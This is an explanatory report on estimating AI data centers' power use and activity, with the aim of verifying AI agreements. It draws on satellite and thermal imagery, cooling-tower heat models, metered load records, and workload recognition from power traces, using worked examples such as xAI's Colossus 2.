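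Other equipment, such as substations, can provide a check. At Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites, the local utility had published one substation's capacity as 150 megawatts. A newer substation looked about the same size in the image, so the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it added another 150. This matched the utility's announcement of an additional 150 megawatts for the site. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

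### Colossus 2: announced, installed and later capacity

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data center belonging to his company xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX), had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that, judging from satellite imagery, the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated record of the site, gives an even lower figure for IT power that month because it counts only the first group of computers.

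| Date | IT power according to Epoch AI | State of the site |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | Gas turbines connected; first group of about 110,000 chips |
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | First array of large dry coolers almost complete, two more under construction |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | First array operating, second about half built |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, generation for about 900 MW |
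| February 25, 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | Third building and three more arrays |

In January the site had an announced capacity of 1,000 megawatts, cooling for about 350 and computers for about 239. Five months later the IT power was close to the announced figure. At a site growing this fast, the date of the image matters more than the error in the cooling model. Relying on the announcement in January would have overestimated the site's IT power by a factor of four, and still using the January estimate in June would have underestimated it by the same factor.

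In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. This forecast was also early, since the figures in the table put that milestone between April and June, whether the peak PUE is 1.2 or 1.4.

The IT power figures through June come from SpaceX's stock-market filing, not from fan counts. Each is the disclosed server power multiplied by 1.14 to account for IT overhead, so the first group's 210 megawatts of servers become 239, and the roughly 830 megawatts by June become 946. Epoch AI used the images to check whether the disclosed expansion had happened, and in June the estimate from cooling equipment was about 10% lower. The generators provided another check. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted about 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May, with a total capacity of about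 1.3 gigawatts, and reported that the site had no utility power. Dividing 1.3 gigawatts by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 megawatts of IT power.

The dates in such records are also uncertain. Epoch AI treated Omaha's first building as operational because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five. It assumed that the third building opened in late June 2026 because little construction remained in mid-May. These are reasonable guesses about when computers could start work, but they don't show that any did. The Federation of American Scientists found a similar limit to daylight imagery in general. Such images work well for following construction, and in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, they showed that a developer had announced the completion of a steel frame before the foundations were fully laid. But once a site is finished, the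 only visible change may be the cars in the parking lot.

### What a thermal camera measures

Thermal images may show whether a data center is running, which daylight images don't, because a working data center gives off heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates infrared satellites as highly feasible for detecting data centers in use, with less than a year of preparation. It suggests that such a site may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. This is a proposal, and later evidence is less encouraging for the satellites most people can use.

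A thermal camera detects infrared radiation, which every surface gives off. The amount depends on temperature:

radiated power per square meter = emissivity × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and emissivity measures how readily the material radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bare metal has a low emissivity and can look much colder than it is. Software corrects for emissivity and for the air between the camera and the ground, then converts the radiation into a surface temperature. The camera therefore measures how warm the top of a roof or fan housing is, not how much heat the site releases.

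A perfectly radiating surface at 300 kelvins (27 °C) gives off about 459 watts per square meter, and warming it by one kelvin adds about 6 watts per square meter. Over a square pixel 100 meters on a side, that increase is about 61 kilowatts. A data center that releases 100 megawatts of heat releases more than 1,600 times as much. The surface in one such pixel would have to be at about 380 °C to radiate all of that heat.

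Nearly all the heat leaves in moving air instead, and warm air is almost transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use. For equipment that doesn't evaporate water,

heat removed = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

If air leaves the coolers 10 kelvins warmer than it entered, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 10 tonnes of air per second. At half that airflow and the same temperature rise, the site is releasing only 50 megawatts, even though the equipment may look equally warm from above. Many coolers automatically adjust their fans to hold a set temperature, which reduces the temperature changes an analyst would look for.

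Large pixels make the measurement harder. The Landsat satellite records surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of heat in cities. If cooling equipment covers a tenth of a pixel and runs 10 kelvins warmer when the site is busy, the pixel as a whole warms by one kelvin. A change from full to half load might move it by only a few tenths of a kelvin, while satellite temperature readings are commonly wrong by a degree or more. When *HeatMat* compared its simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat image, the pattern of warm and cool areas was similar but the absolute temperatures differed, possibly because the image lacked corrections for the atmosphere and emissivity. Comparing parts of one image is therefore safer than relying on a single temperature.

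One Landsat satellite images a site every 16 days, or at most 23 times a year, and clouds block some of those images. Two Landsat satellites now operate, which halves the interval to eight days, but each image still shows only a moment. A site could finish a two-week training run between clear images, or be idle when the satellite passes. Sunshine can heat a dark roof far more than the machines inside do, and wind cools it, so night images are usually more informative.

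The type of cooling also affects what a thermal image shows. Air-cooled equipment warms its own housings and fans, which a sharp image can show. A cooling tower gives off moist air, and the droplets in its plume can partly hide the warm interior. A site that sends its heat into a river, or into pipes that warm nearby homes, may have little warm equipment of its own.

### The dispute over data heat islands

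Claims in 2026 that satellites could detect the heat of data centers over whole neighborhoods would, if true, have helped verifiers considerably. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) used surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments between 2004 and 2024, on a 500-meter grid. For 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas, it compared each site's temperature around its opening date with its average over earlier months or years. The paper reported that the surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average after the sites opened, with increases ranging from 0.3 °C to 9.1 °C. It also reported an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers away and some effect out to 10 kilometers.

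The study did not compare data centers with other new buildings. It assumed that the warming came from the computers, although a new data center also replaces fields with roofs and parking lots. The writer Andy Masley argued in a blog post that this change of surface explains nearly all of the warming. On a sunny day, built surfaces can be 20 °C hotter than grass. If they cover a tenth of a 500-meter pixel, the pixel's average rises by 2 °C, even if the surrounding land stays at the same temperature.

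Masley also calculated how far waste heat could warm the ground. If a 100-megawatt site delivered all its heat to the ground within 1.6 kilometers, which is impossible, each of the about 8 million square meters would receive 12.5 watts. The ground loses at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, so sustaining the 1.5 °C that Marinoni and colleagues reported at that distance would take at least 15 watts per square meter, more than the site could supply. Masley guessed that 2% to 5% of the heat actually reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

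The jump in reported temperature when the data centers opened remained unexplained. Construction should have warmed the surface earlier and more gradually. Masley first suggested that roofs and parking lots are built near the end of construction, then withdrew the part about roofs after readers pointed out that roofs are often cooler than a building site. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either. Operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years, so the temperature should have kept rising.

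Jiawei Jing and colleagues used 13 years of thermal satellite images to study 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. They compared these with control sites and separated day from night. Their study appeared in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026, and *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarizes it for the journal's publisher. After a data center opened, the surface was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and the warming across a cluster several kilometers wide was below 0.3 °C. In drier climates, night warming appeared during construction, before the servers were installed. The regional warming in the earlier claim would have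 required 6 to 43 times as much heat as the sites could release.

Masley expected new buildings to warm the surface by day, but the Japanese sites cooled it. The direction evidently depends on the roof, the paving and what was there before. Either way, coarse satellite readings of a data center mostly reflect the material of its surfaces. If an operator shut down every server in one of these buildings, the change in a 500-meter pixel would probably be too small to notice. The Japanese study also found that in dry climates, air within a few hundred meters of concentrated cooling vents can be up to 1 °C warmer. This effect might be useful to a verifier, but measuring it requires thermometers near the site.

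### Sharper images from satellites and drones

Finer pixels avoid much of this trouble because they can separate a chiller from the roof around it. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels, about 800 of which would fit into one Landsat pixel. The image shows distinct warm areas at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu states that these show which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

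Transformers are a promising target because most of the heat they produce under load comes from current in their windings and rises with the square of that current. A heavily loaded transformer should therefore be noticeably warmer than a lightly loaded neighbor of the same design. Converting that temperature difference into megawatts would require the transformer's specifications and the local weather. SatVu did not publish an estimate of the mine's power or a comparison with meter readings. Analysts can use the image to judge whether equipment is on, but not to estimate its load.

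The image most likely dates from 2023, although SatVu described it as showing near-real-time activity. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the company's only thermal satellite failed in December of that year. The same article notes that Riot Platforms owns a 700-megawatt mine in Rockdale, though SatVu didn't name the site. A verifier would need many images of the same place, and in December 2025 SatVu had no working satellite to take them.

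Aircraft and drones give still finer detail, down to centimeters, and can view equipment from the side. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that flying them over another country requires either its cooperation or a covert operation. In the United States, they have already produced useful evidence. In April 2025, one of the flights that revealed the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1 carried a thermal camera, and Gas Outlook reports that 33 of the site's 35 turbines were giving off heat. In January 2026, the news outlet Floodlight flew a thermal drone near the power plant that serves Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* counts 27 turbines parked there, and its *Inside the reporting* says the images showed more than a dozen running without permits.

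Thermal images show whether a turbine is running much more clearly than whether a chiller is, because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air. If a site has no utility power, the number of running turbines limits how much power it can draw. For example, if each turbine is rated at 20 megawatts and 15 are hot, the site is using at most 300 megawatts, plus whatever its batteries supply. It could be using much less, because operators often run several turbines at partial load so that the others can take over if one fails.

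Epoch AI also uses thermal drone images to help determine when a data center starts operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment, but not to calculate load.

### What power plants and reactors can teach

As of December 2026, no public study appears to have compared thermal estimates of a data center's load with its metered load. The nearest evidence comes from power plants and reactors, which also release heat through cooling towers and whose operators record how much. Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in South Carolina, has worked on such thermal estimates for decades, partly to estimate activity at suspected weapons sites.

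*Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software that uses a thermal image of a cooling tower to estimate how fast the tower releases heat. The program starts with an assumed temperature for the water entering the tower, calculates how warm the tower's exhaust and surfaces would then be, and adjusts the assumed temperature until the result matches the image. It needs the air temperature, the humidity, the water flow, the tower's dimensions and whether the fans are on. If the camera is more than about 45 degrees from vertical, the rim around the fan completely hides the warm opening, so the program has to rely on the outer surfaces and the estimate is much less certain. Often the pixels are too large to separate the opening from the deck around it, so the program calculates an average over both.

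The laboratory tested the tower model against water temperatures measured at its own cooling towers. Heat output is proportional to the drop in water temperature, so an error in the calculated drop causes a proportional error in the heat estimate. In one set of readings with the fan on, the average drop was 3.18 °C and the model calculated 3.90 °C, which is 23% too high. With the fan off and the load low, the average drop was 0.81 °C and the model calculated 0.73 °C, but the typical error in a single reading was 0.72 °C, almost as large as the drop itself. The weapons sites that prompted the work often circulated warm water for long periods with the fans off.

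Thermal images can track a large change in a nuclear plant's output. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* found that the highest infrared temperature in the plume fell clearly as one of the Georgia plant's reactors shut down, and that the fall agreed with calculations from the tower's energy balance. The size of the visible plume was harder to use because estimates from video cameras were typically 20% to 30% larger than the simulated plume, and one was twice as large.

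The best public accuracy figures come from ordinary photographs of steam plumes. Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, placed eight cameras around the 12-fan cooling tower of a gas-fired power plant that released 400 to 700 megawatts of waste heat, about as much as a very large AI data center. They measured the volume of 289 plumes. For each one, they raised the exhaust temperature in a physical model until the simulated plume matched the real one in size, then calculated the heat released. The average estimate was within 6% to 12% of the plant's records, depending on which weather data they used.

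Single estimates were much worse. Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, reexamined the same 289 cases and found errors of up to 118%. The model's estimates accounted for only 36% of the variation in the plant's output. Weather was a large part of the problem, since an error of 1 °C in the dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses) increased the average error by 17%. Averaging more than 50 cases reduced the error to below 5%.

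Given that pattern, averaging many images might give a verifier a fair estimate of a site's typical load, but not a history of when it was busy. With one Landsat image every 16 days, collecting 50 would take more than two years even if the sky were always clear.

A neural network did far better on single cases, accounting for more than 95% of the variation, including in cases that Sobecki and colleagues had left out of its training. But its inputs included the plant's operating data as well as weather and plume measurements, and every case came from the same tower. Nobody knows how well it would work at another power plant, let alone a data center.

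The energy balance applies to any cooling tower, so these methods could in principle work at a data center that evaporates water, especially for detecting large changes at one site over time. They are less suited to the dry coolers and air-cooled chillers at sites such as Colossus 2. Dry equipment produces no visible plume, and its heat output depends on fan speeds that a still image doesn't show. An analyst could calibrate a model by comparing thermal images with metered load for several months, as the Savannah River researchers did with plant records. The operator would have to share its meter readings for this, so the thermal model would be useful mainly as a later check if the operator stopped sharing them.

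## Turning a metered load record into a history of use

A load record from a site's own meter can show when the site was busy, which satellite images mostly can't. But the readings also rise in hot weather and when a new hall opens, and they stay well above zero when the servers are idle. The analyst has to separate these effects from changes in computing. The steps below assume that no other load, generator or battery shares the meter.

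### What a monthly total gives

Suppose a data center uses 57,600 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month (720 hours). Its average facility power is 57,600 ÷ 720 = 80 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.25, its average IT power is 80 ÷ 1.25 = 64 megawatts. If the analyst knows only that the PUE is between 1.1 and 1.4, the average IT power is between 57 and 73 megawatts.

The PUE should describe the same month as the metered load. A site with a yearly PUE of 1.25 might have 1.35 in July and 1.15 in January, so a metered load of 80 megawatts would correspond to about 59 megawatts of IT power in July and 70 in January.

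### Aligning and cleaning the readings

The analyst first converts each interval reading from energy to power. For example, 20 megawatt-hours in 15 minutes is 80 megawatts. The analyst also needs to know whether each timestamp marks the start or end of its interval, and whether the clock follows daylight saving time. A one-hour mistake shifts the daily peak and pairs each reading with the wrong temperature.

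If a site has several meters, the analyst adds up their readings for each interval. UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid in London and southeast England, does this for a public dataset, a rare exception to the usual confidentiality. The dataset gives half-hourly readings since January 2023 for about 100 anonymous data centers, as percentages of the power each site has booked.

Percentages like these can mislead. Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, which analyzed 96 of the sites, points out that the percentage falls when a site books more capacity, even if it uses as much electricity as before. A site that draws 30 of its 60 booked megawatts drops from 50% to 25% if it books another 60. Analysts should ask for the load in megawatts when it is available.

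The next step is to deal with gaps and faulty readings. *Power Modeling for Effective Datacenter Planning and Compute Management* (Radovanovic, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google cleans five-minute readings from its power distribution units, each of which typically supplies a few thousand machines. Google fills short gaps with a straight line and removes readings in which power changes far more than the servers' activity could explain. It also removes readings below 80% of the day's median, because these rare drops coincide with maintenance lasting an hour or two. This suits Google's goal of predicting normal operation, but a verifier should mark such readings and keep them, since a sudden drop may be the shutdown that an agreement requires.

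### Removing weather-driven cooling

The usual correction for the extra cooling on hot days is a regression, which estimates from past readings how much power goes with each degree of outdoor temperature. A simple version is

facility power = base + slope × degrees above a threshold

Below the threshold, temperature makes little difference to the load. The analyst tries several thresholds and keeps the one that fits best. If the example site draws 76 megawatts on cool days and 0.8 megawatts more for each degree above 18 °C, the analyst subtracts 9.6 megawatts for the weather on a 30 °C afternoon.

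Correcting for weather can also remove real computing. Temperatures peak in the afternoon, and user requests may too. If they do, the regression attributes some of the computing load to the weather. Giving each hour of the week its own baseline load avoids most of this, because the regression then compares hot Tuesday afternoons with cool ones. The slope of load against temperature also depends on how much heat the servers produce, so a slope estimated when the building is half empty will be too low once it is full.

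Weather affects metered load most at small sites. Computer Weekly links heatwaves to sharp rises in load in July and August 2025 at sites with low-voltage connections. It reports that older air conditioners can draw two or three times their normal power above 30 °C.

### Estimating the idle floor

The idle floor is the power a site draws when its servers are switched on but have no work. If the site has ever been idle, the lowest weather-corrected readings show the floor directly. Many sites are never idle, so even their lowest readings include a good deal of power used for computing.

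The alternative is to estimate the floor from the hardware up. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured servers with four H100 GPUs and two CPUs. An idle server drew about 420 watts, or 12% of its chips' combined rating of 3,520 watts. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, puts the floor of a whole facility at 20–25% of nearly full power. The facility figure may be higher because pumps, fans and network equipment also keep running. Lei and colleagues found that servers holding a loaded but inactive model draw more power than empty ones, so the floor is better treated as a range.

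### Finding new halls and shutdowns

A new hall raises both the minimum and maximum load, so the analyst has to divide the record into periods in which the equipment stayed the same. Change-point methods do this automatically. For each possible date, the software calculates the average power before and after, and measures how far the readings lie from those two averages. It splits the record at the date with the smallest total squared distance, then repeats the search within each part. It stops when another split would barely improve the fit, because otherwise it would eventually put a change point at every weekend.

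A data center can grow substantially within a few months. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, reconstructed the hourly power of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba over 185 days. Average facility power rose in steps as Alibaba added capacity, from 46 megawatts in the first week to 64 in the last. An analyst who fitted one floor and one maximum to the whole record would mistake much of this growth for busier servers.

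A step up in the load record can have different causes. A new hall should raise the quietest hours as well as the busiest, but a training run that lasts for months in an existing hall does the same. Dated satellite images and permits can help distinguish the two. Computer Weekly attributes a jagged rise at the largest UK sites from November 2025 to training on new Nvidia chips, partly because a 16-megawatt AI cluster opened in Surrey that month. The timing fits, but the sites are anonymous, and operators testing new servers or running ordinary inference could produce a similar rise.

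Sudden drops are also ambiguous, because a site may have switched to backup power. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model with steady loads, connecting 80% of the equipment at full demand produces exactly the same voltage and current as connecting all of it at 80% demand. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs either a recording fast enough to capture the first moments of the drop or separate data on how much power the servers were demanding.

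### From power to server activity

The simplest model of a server treats power as a straight line between idle and full load. *Computing server power modeling in a data center* (2020), a survey, traces a common form to work from 2006:

power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × activity

Turned around, it gives activity from a power reading:

activity = (power − idle power) ÷ (maximum power − idle power)

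The maximum should be what the servers draw when they are all working, which can be well below their rating. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power drawn by real training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference jobs ten times a second. They used these measurements to simulate a year at two sites, minute by minute. One was a 10-megawatt site for training and fine-tuning, where jobs arrived in a pattern taken from a Shanghai AI Laboratory log. The other was a 1-megawatt inference site, where requests followed a pattern published by Microsoft. They ran each simulation at four levels of occupancy, the average share of servers in use.

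| Average occupancy | Average power, 10 MW training site | Average power, 1 MW inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 0.26 MW |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 0.39 MW |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 0.53 MW |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 0.66 MW |

The training site's power draw rises in an almost exactly straight line with the share of servers occupied, from 1.2 megawatts when all are idle to 7.1 megawatts when all are occupied. The site never drew more than about 73% of its 10-megawatt rating, and the inference site peaked at 80% of its own rating. An analyst who used the training site's rating as its draw at full occupancy would convert 5.91 megawatts into an occupancy of 54% instead of 80%.

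Suppose the example site, whose IT equipment draws 64 megawatts, has servers like these rated at 100 megawatts in total. They would draw 12 megawatts idle and 71 megawatts fully occupied, so average occupancy was (64 − 12) ÷ (71 − 12), or 88%. A PUE of 1.4 would give 77%, and a PUE of 1.1 would give 103%. Since occupancy can't exceed 100%, either the PUE is above 1.1 or the servers draw more power than the model assumes.

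The line is straight partly because the simulation adds up servers that are either idle or running one of a few recorded jobs. The simulation leaves out cooling, and Vercellino and colleagues didn't compare it with meter readings from a real AI facility. An occupied server may also be calculating or waiting for data, so occupancy doesn't measure the number of operations.

Even an analyst who knows what every GPU is doing can't calculate a site's power precisely. Li had hourly records of how much Alibaba's GPUs were in use, but no metered power data. Mid-range assumptions about idle power, PUE and other factors gave an average of 52.3 megawatts. Varying those assumptions at random 300 times gave a range of about 46 to 69 megawatts, excluding the highest and lowest 5% of results. An analyst inferring activity from metered power faces the same uncertainties.

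### What machine learning adds to regression

Machine learning can handle curved relationships and many inputs at once, such as the number of machines of each type. In Google's tests, Radovanovic and colleagues compared a regression with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The regression used three straight lines, for low, medium and high processor use. Google fitted it separately to each power distribution unit every day, using the previous week's readings, and it took about two days to adapt to new hardware. The main advantage of machine learning was that it worked on equipment absent from its training data.

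On ordinary days the methods were about equally accurate, with average errors below 5% for more than 95% of the units. They differed more when Google shut down low-priority work in eight clusters. During the shutdowns, a random forest that predicted each machine's power separately had an average error below 6% in every cluster, and the simpler models matched it in only some. Its average error was 2.23% on 47 units that Google had left out of its training data.

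These models predict power from activity. Using them in reverse to infer activity can turn a small error in power into a large error in activity. If a hall draws 80 megawatts at its quietest and 100 at its busiest, a 5% error at 90 megawatts is 4.5 megawatts, almost a quarter of that range. Google's machines with GPUs or similar chips also had a narrow power range when those chips' power depended only weakly on processor use. This made their power easy to predict, but would make their activity hard to infer.

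To learn the reverse relationship, a model needs labels: power readings paired with what the servers were doing at the time. The labels might be occupancy from the job scheduler, readings from the chips' own counters, or the type of each job. The operator normally holds all of these. Public data tend to have only half of each pair, since the UK records contain power without activity and Alibaba's contain activity without power. NLR's *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* has both, but its measurements come from one research computer. (NLR is the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, where Vercellino and colleagues work.)

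The analyst should then test the model on whole sites that it wasn't fitted to. Testing on random readings held out from the same site is too easy, because a reading at 2:15 closely resembles its neighbors at 2:00 and 2:30. *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026) warns that purely data-driven models can fit their training data closely and still be unreliable under unfamiliar conditions. Google's 47 held-out units are a better test, but they belong to the same company as the training units and contain familiar types of machine. A verifier would often have to apply a model to a company that contributed no labels.

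### Recognizing supercomputer jobs

More frequent power readings, taken closer to the computers, can show which program is running. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the current entering a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory 120 times a second. They ran each of a set of standard scientific test programs 50 times and cut the recordings into two-second windows. They then trained a random forest on features such as the spread of the readings in each window and wavelet coefficients, which measure short-lived fluctuations of different lengths.

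Copos and Peisert report precision of up to 97% (the share of identifications that were right) and recall of up to 95% (the share of true cases found). Results varied greatly between programs. The method recognized three heavy programs perfectly when each ran alone, but found only 3% of the cases of one program with no distinctive pattern. To imitate a shared rack, they added recordings together. Average accuracy fell as they added more, but one heavy program was still recognizable among ten others, with precision and recall of about 93%.

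In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues applied the same idea to a single IBM server, using meters at the wall socket that took 200 readings a second. Their classifier compared each new recording with the most similar known ones. On a measure combining precision and recall, it scored 98% for one version of the test programs and 85% for a version written to run as separate processes that exchange messages.

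Both classifiers can only choose among known programs, so they give an unfamiliar job the name of whichever one it most resembles. Granados, Probst and colleagues, in *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, address part of this problem by splitting a recording into phases and matching each one separately, so that a new combination of known tasks is still recognizable. A project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Power profile monitoring and tracking evolution system wide HPC workloads*, uses an "open-set" classifier, which can also report that a job matches no known program. That would suit a verifier better, but Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that studies of this kind assume the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

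### Does training look flat while inference follows the day?

A common rule of thumb is that a flat load means training and a daily cycle means inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* explains that a training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so its hourly power use looks like a steady industrial load, while power use for inference rises and falls with user demand.

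The precise figures that seem to support the rule are synthetic, not measured. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity Through Coordinated Grid and Data Center* (2026) gives load factors (average power divided by peak power, not by capacity) of 98.7% for training, 92.3% for inference and 95.4% for a mixture. Each figure describes one day generated by Berkeley Lab's *Shape Maker* (2026), a program that produces hypothetical loads from settings the user chooses. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) also contrasts training and inference, but its graph is only an illustration, with no measured time scale.

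In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues based on real usage logs, the training site and the inference site both had a daily cycle. Researchers submitted more training jobs after 8 a.m., with peaks after 4 p.m., and inference requests climbed after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. Both cycles faded at 80% occupancy. At the training site, about three quarters of jobs then had to wait, for six and a half hours on average, and the queue kept the servers busy overnight. But that site ran thousands of small jobs a day, so we can infer little from it about a site with one enormous training run.

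Alibaba's GPUs are the opposite exception, because their load was nearly flat even though it included inference for live users. Li found that facility power varied by only about 6% within a typical day. The load looks flat partly because the reconstruction assumes that a GPU serving live requests draws at least 43% of its rated power, however few requests it gets. The GPUs also did training, offline inference and development work, which don't have to follow users' daily schedule.

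Operators can fill quiet hours with other work. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers for inference over one 24-hour period, with a peak of 278, and at night it used the spare ones for research and training. If the reassigned servers stay busy, the site's total power hardly changes between noon and midnight, even though the mix of work is different.

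Electricity use at metered sites also varies, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) reports load factors above 67% for large UK data centers and above 52% for hyperscale sites in Texas, where daily and seasonal swings were stronger. These figures don't separate AI from other computing, or computing from cooling.

The rule therefore describes single jobs better than whole sites, and Kimpson and colleagues note that a data center rarely runs one job at a time. A flat hourly record could come from training, from inference servers that are always full, or from a schedule like DeepSeek's. A daily cycle shows that some of the work, or the cooling, varies with the time of day, but the site may also be running a steady training job.

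### What hourly, 15-minute and one-second data can show

Hourly readings are enough for most of the steps above. They show daily and weekly patterns, shutdowns of several hours and the addition of new halls, and they can be paired with the hourly temperatures that weather stations publish. They show short interruptions poorly. If a job at the example site stops for ten minutes and facility power falls from 80 megawatts to 20, the hourly reading drops only to 70 megawatts, the same as if an eighth of the load had been off for the whole hour.

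Suppose a stop cuts a data center's load from 80 megawatts to 20 for 10 minutes. In 15-minute data, the reading falls to 40 megawatts if the whole stop fits into one interval, or to 60 in each of two intervals if it is split evenly between them. The analyst can see that something large stopped, and when, to within a quarter of an hour. This resolution is good for identifying the start and end of big jobs, maintenance, and restarts that take more than a few minutes. A 30-second stop of the same depth would lower the reading by only 2 megawatts, a change easily lost among others.

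One-second data show both stops clearly, including how quickly the power fell. The speed of the fall helps separate computing from weather, because servers can drop to idle power within seconds while outdoor temperature changes over hours. One-second data can also show how a job begins. The fine-tuning jobs that Vercellino and colleagues recorded spent about three minutes loading the model and data before settling into their normal pattern. At a large site, though, many small jobs overlap and blur these details. One reading a second is also too slow to capture the once-a-second rhythm of training. The methods that recognized individual supercomputer programs used 120 or 200 readings a second from a single rack or server.

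## Separating the computers from other loads, generators and batteries

A meter measures a data center's load directly only if nothing else is connected to it. Many meters also cover a factory or another tenant, and many sites have their own generators or batteries. The analyst has to know or estimate how much power each of these was using or supplying before working out how much went to the computers.

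### The net-load equation

The power that a site or substation takes from the grid at any moment is

grid import = data-center load + other loads − on-site generation + storage charging

The last term is negative when a battery discharges. Rearranging gives the term the analyst wants:

data-center load = grid import − other loads + on-site generation − storage charging

Suppose a substation draws 100 megawatts from the grid. A factory supplied by the substation uses 30 megawatts, gas turbines at the data center produce 20, and a battery there is charging at 10. The data center's load is 100 − 30 + 20 − 10 = 80 megawatts. This is facility power, so the analyst still has to correct for cooling and PUE. The table shows how the answer changes if the analyst knows only the range of a term.

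| Unobserved term | Known limits | Possible data-center load |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 80 MW |
| Factory load | 10 to 45 MW | 65 to 100 MW |
| Turbine output | 0 to 50 MW | 60 to 110 MW |
| Battery | Charging or discharging at up to 15 MW | 75 to 105 MW |
| All three | As above | 40 to 155 MW |

The effect on an estimate of activity is larger. If this data center draws 25 megawatts when idle and 100 at most, a load of 80 megawatts means it is (80 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 73%, busy. Without the turbine data, it could be anywhere from 47% to 100% busy. A separate estimate of capacity, for example from satellite images, can rule out loads that the site couldn't draw. Here it would lower the maximum load estimated without turbine data from 155 megawatts to 100.

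### Factories and cloud servers on the same substation

If a factory shares the substation, the simplest remedy is to subtract its interval readings, which the utility normally collects for billing, from the substation's. But subtraction increases the relative error. If the substation carries 200 megawatts, the factory uses 120 and both readings are accurate to within 1%, the 80-megawatt difference could be off by up to 3.2 megawatts, or 4%. An equally accurate meter on the data center's supply line would be off by at most 0.8 megawatts.

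The electricity used by ordinary cloud servers is harder to subtract than a factory's, because the servers often share a building and a cooling system with AI servers and the utility doesn't meter them separately. The solution is to give each hall that holds AI chips a submeter, which measures one branch of the site's wiring. Large operators often have submeters already, such as those on Google's power distribution units. A verifier would have to check the operator's submeters or install its own, and would need the wiring plan to confirm which machines are on which branch.

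### Estimating each load from the total

Load disaggregation uses software to estimate the power of individual machines from a reading of their total. Research on it dates to 1985 and has mostly concerned homes, where appliances often switch on one at a time and each causes a recognizable jump in the total, whereas in a factory many machines run at once. Current methods typically train a neural network on data from a period when every machine has its own submeter. The network then estimates each machine's power from the total alone.

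*SEDR-Seq2P* (Haddad, Jerbi and Smaali, 2026) compared six such networks on public data from one factory. The data are per-second readings over 111 days from eight machines, including milling machines, pelletizers and exhaust fans. On average, the networks accounted for 80–85% of the variation in a machine's power and scored 87–88% for matching the times when it was operating. Their error in a machine's total energy averaged only about 3–4.5%, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel over time. The networks did not differ significantly in accuracy. If these results carried over to a data center, disaggregation would give a fair estimate of its monthly energy and a less reliable history of when it was busy.

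These results may not hold at other sites, since the networks were trained on submeter data from the same factory. *Industrial Energy Disaggregation with Digital Twin-generated Dataset and Efficient Data Augmentation* (Internò, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated industrial sites outside their training data. The error was 0.451, where zero is perfect. Adding random variations to the training data reduced it to 0.290, and variations produced by the paper's own method reduced it to 0.093. Accuracy at an unfamiliar site therefore depends heavily on how well the training data resemble it. *Nonintrusive Load Monitoring for Machines used in Manufacturing* (Gebbe, 2019) estimated the energy of most loads in two case studies with an accuracy of 85% or more. None of these tests included a data center.

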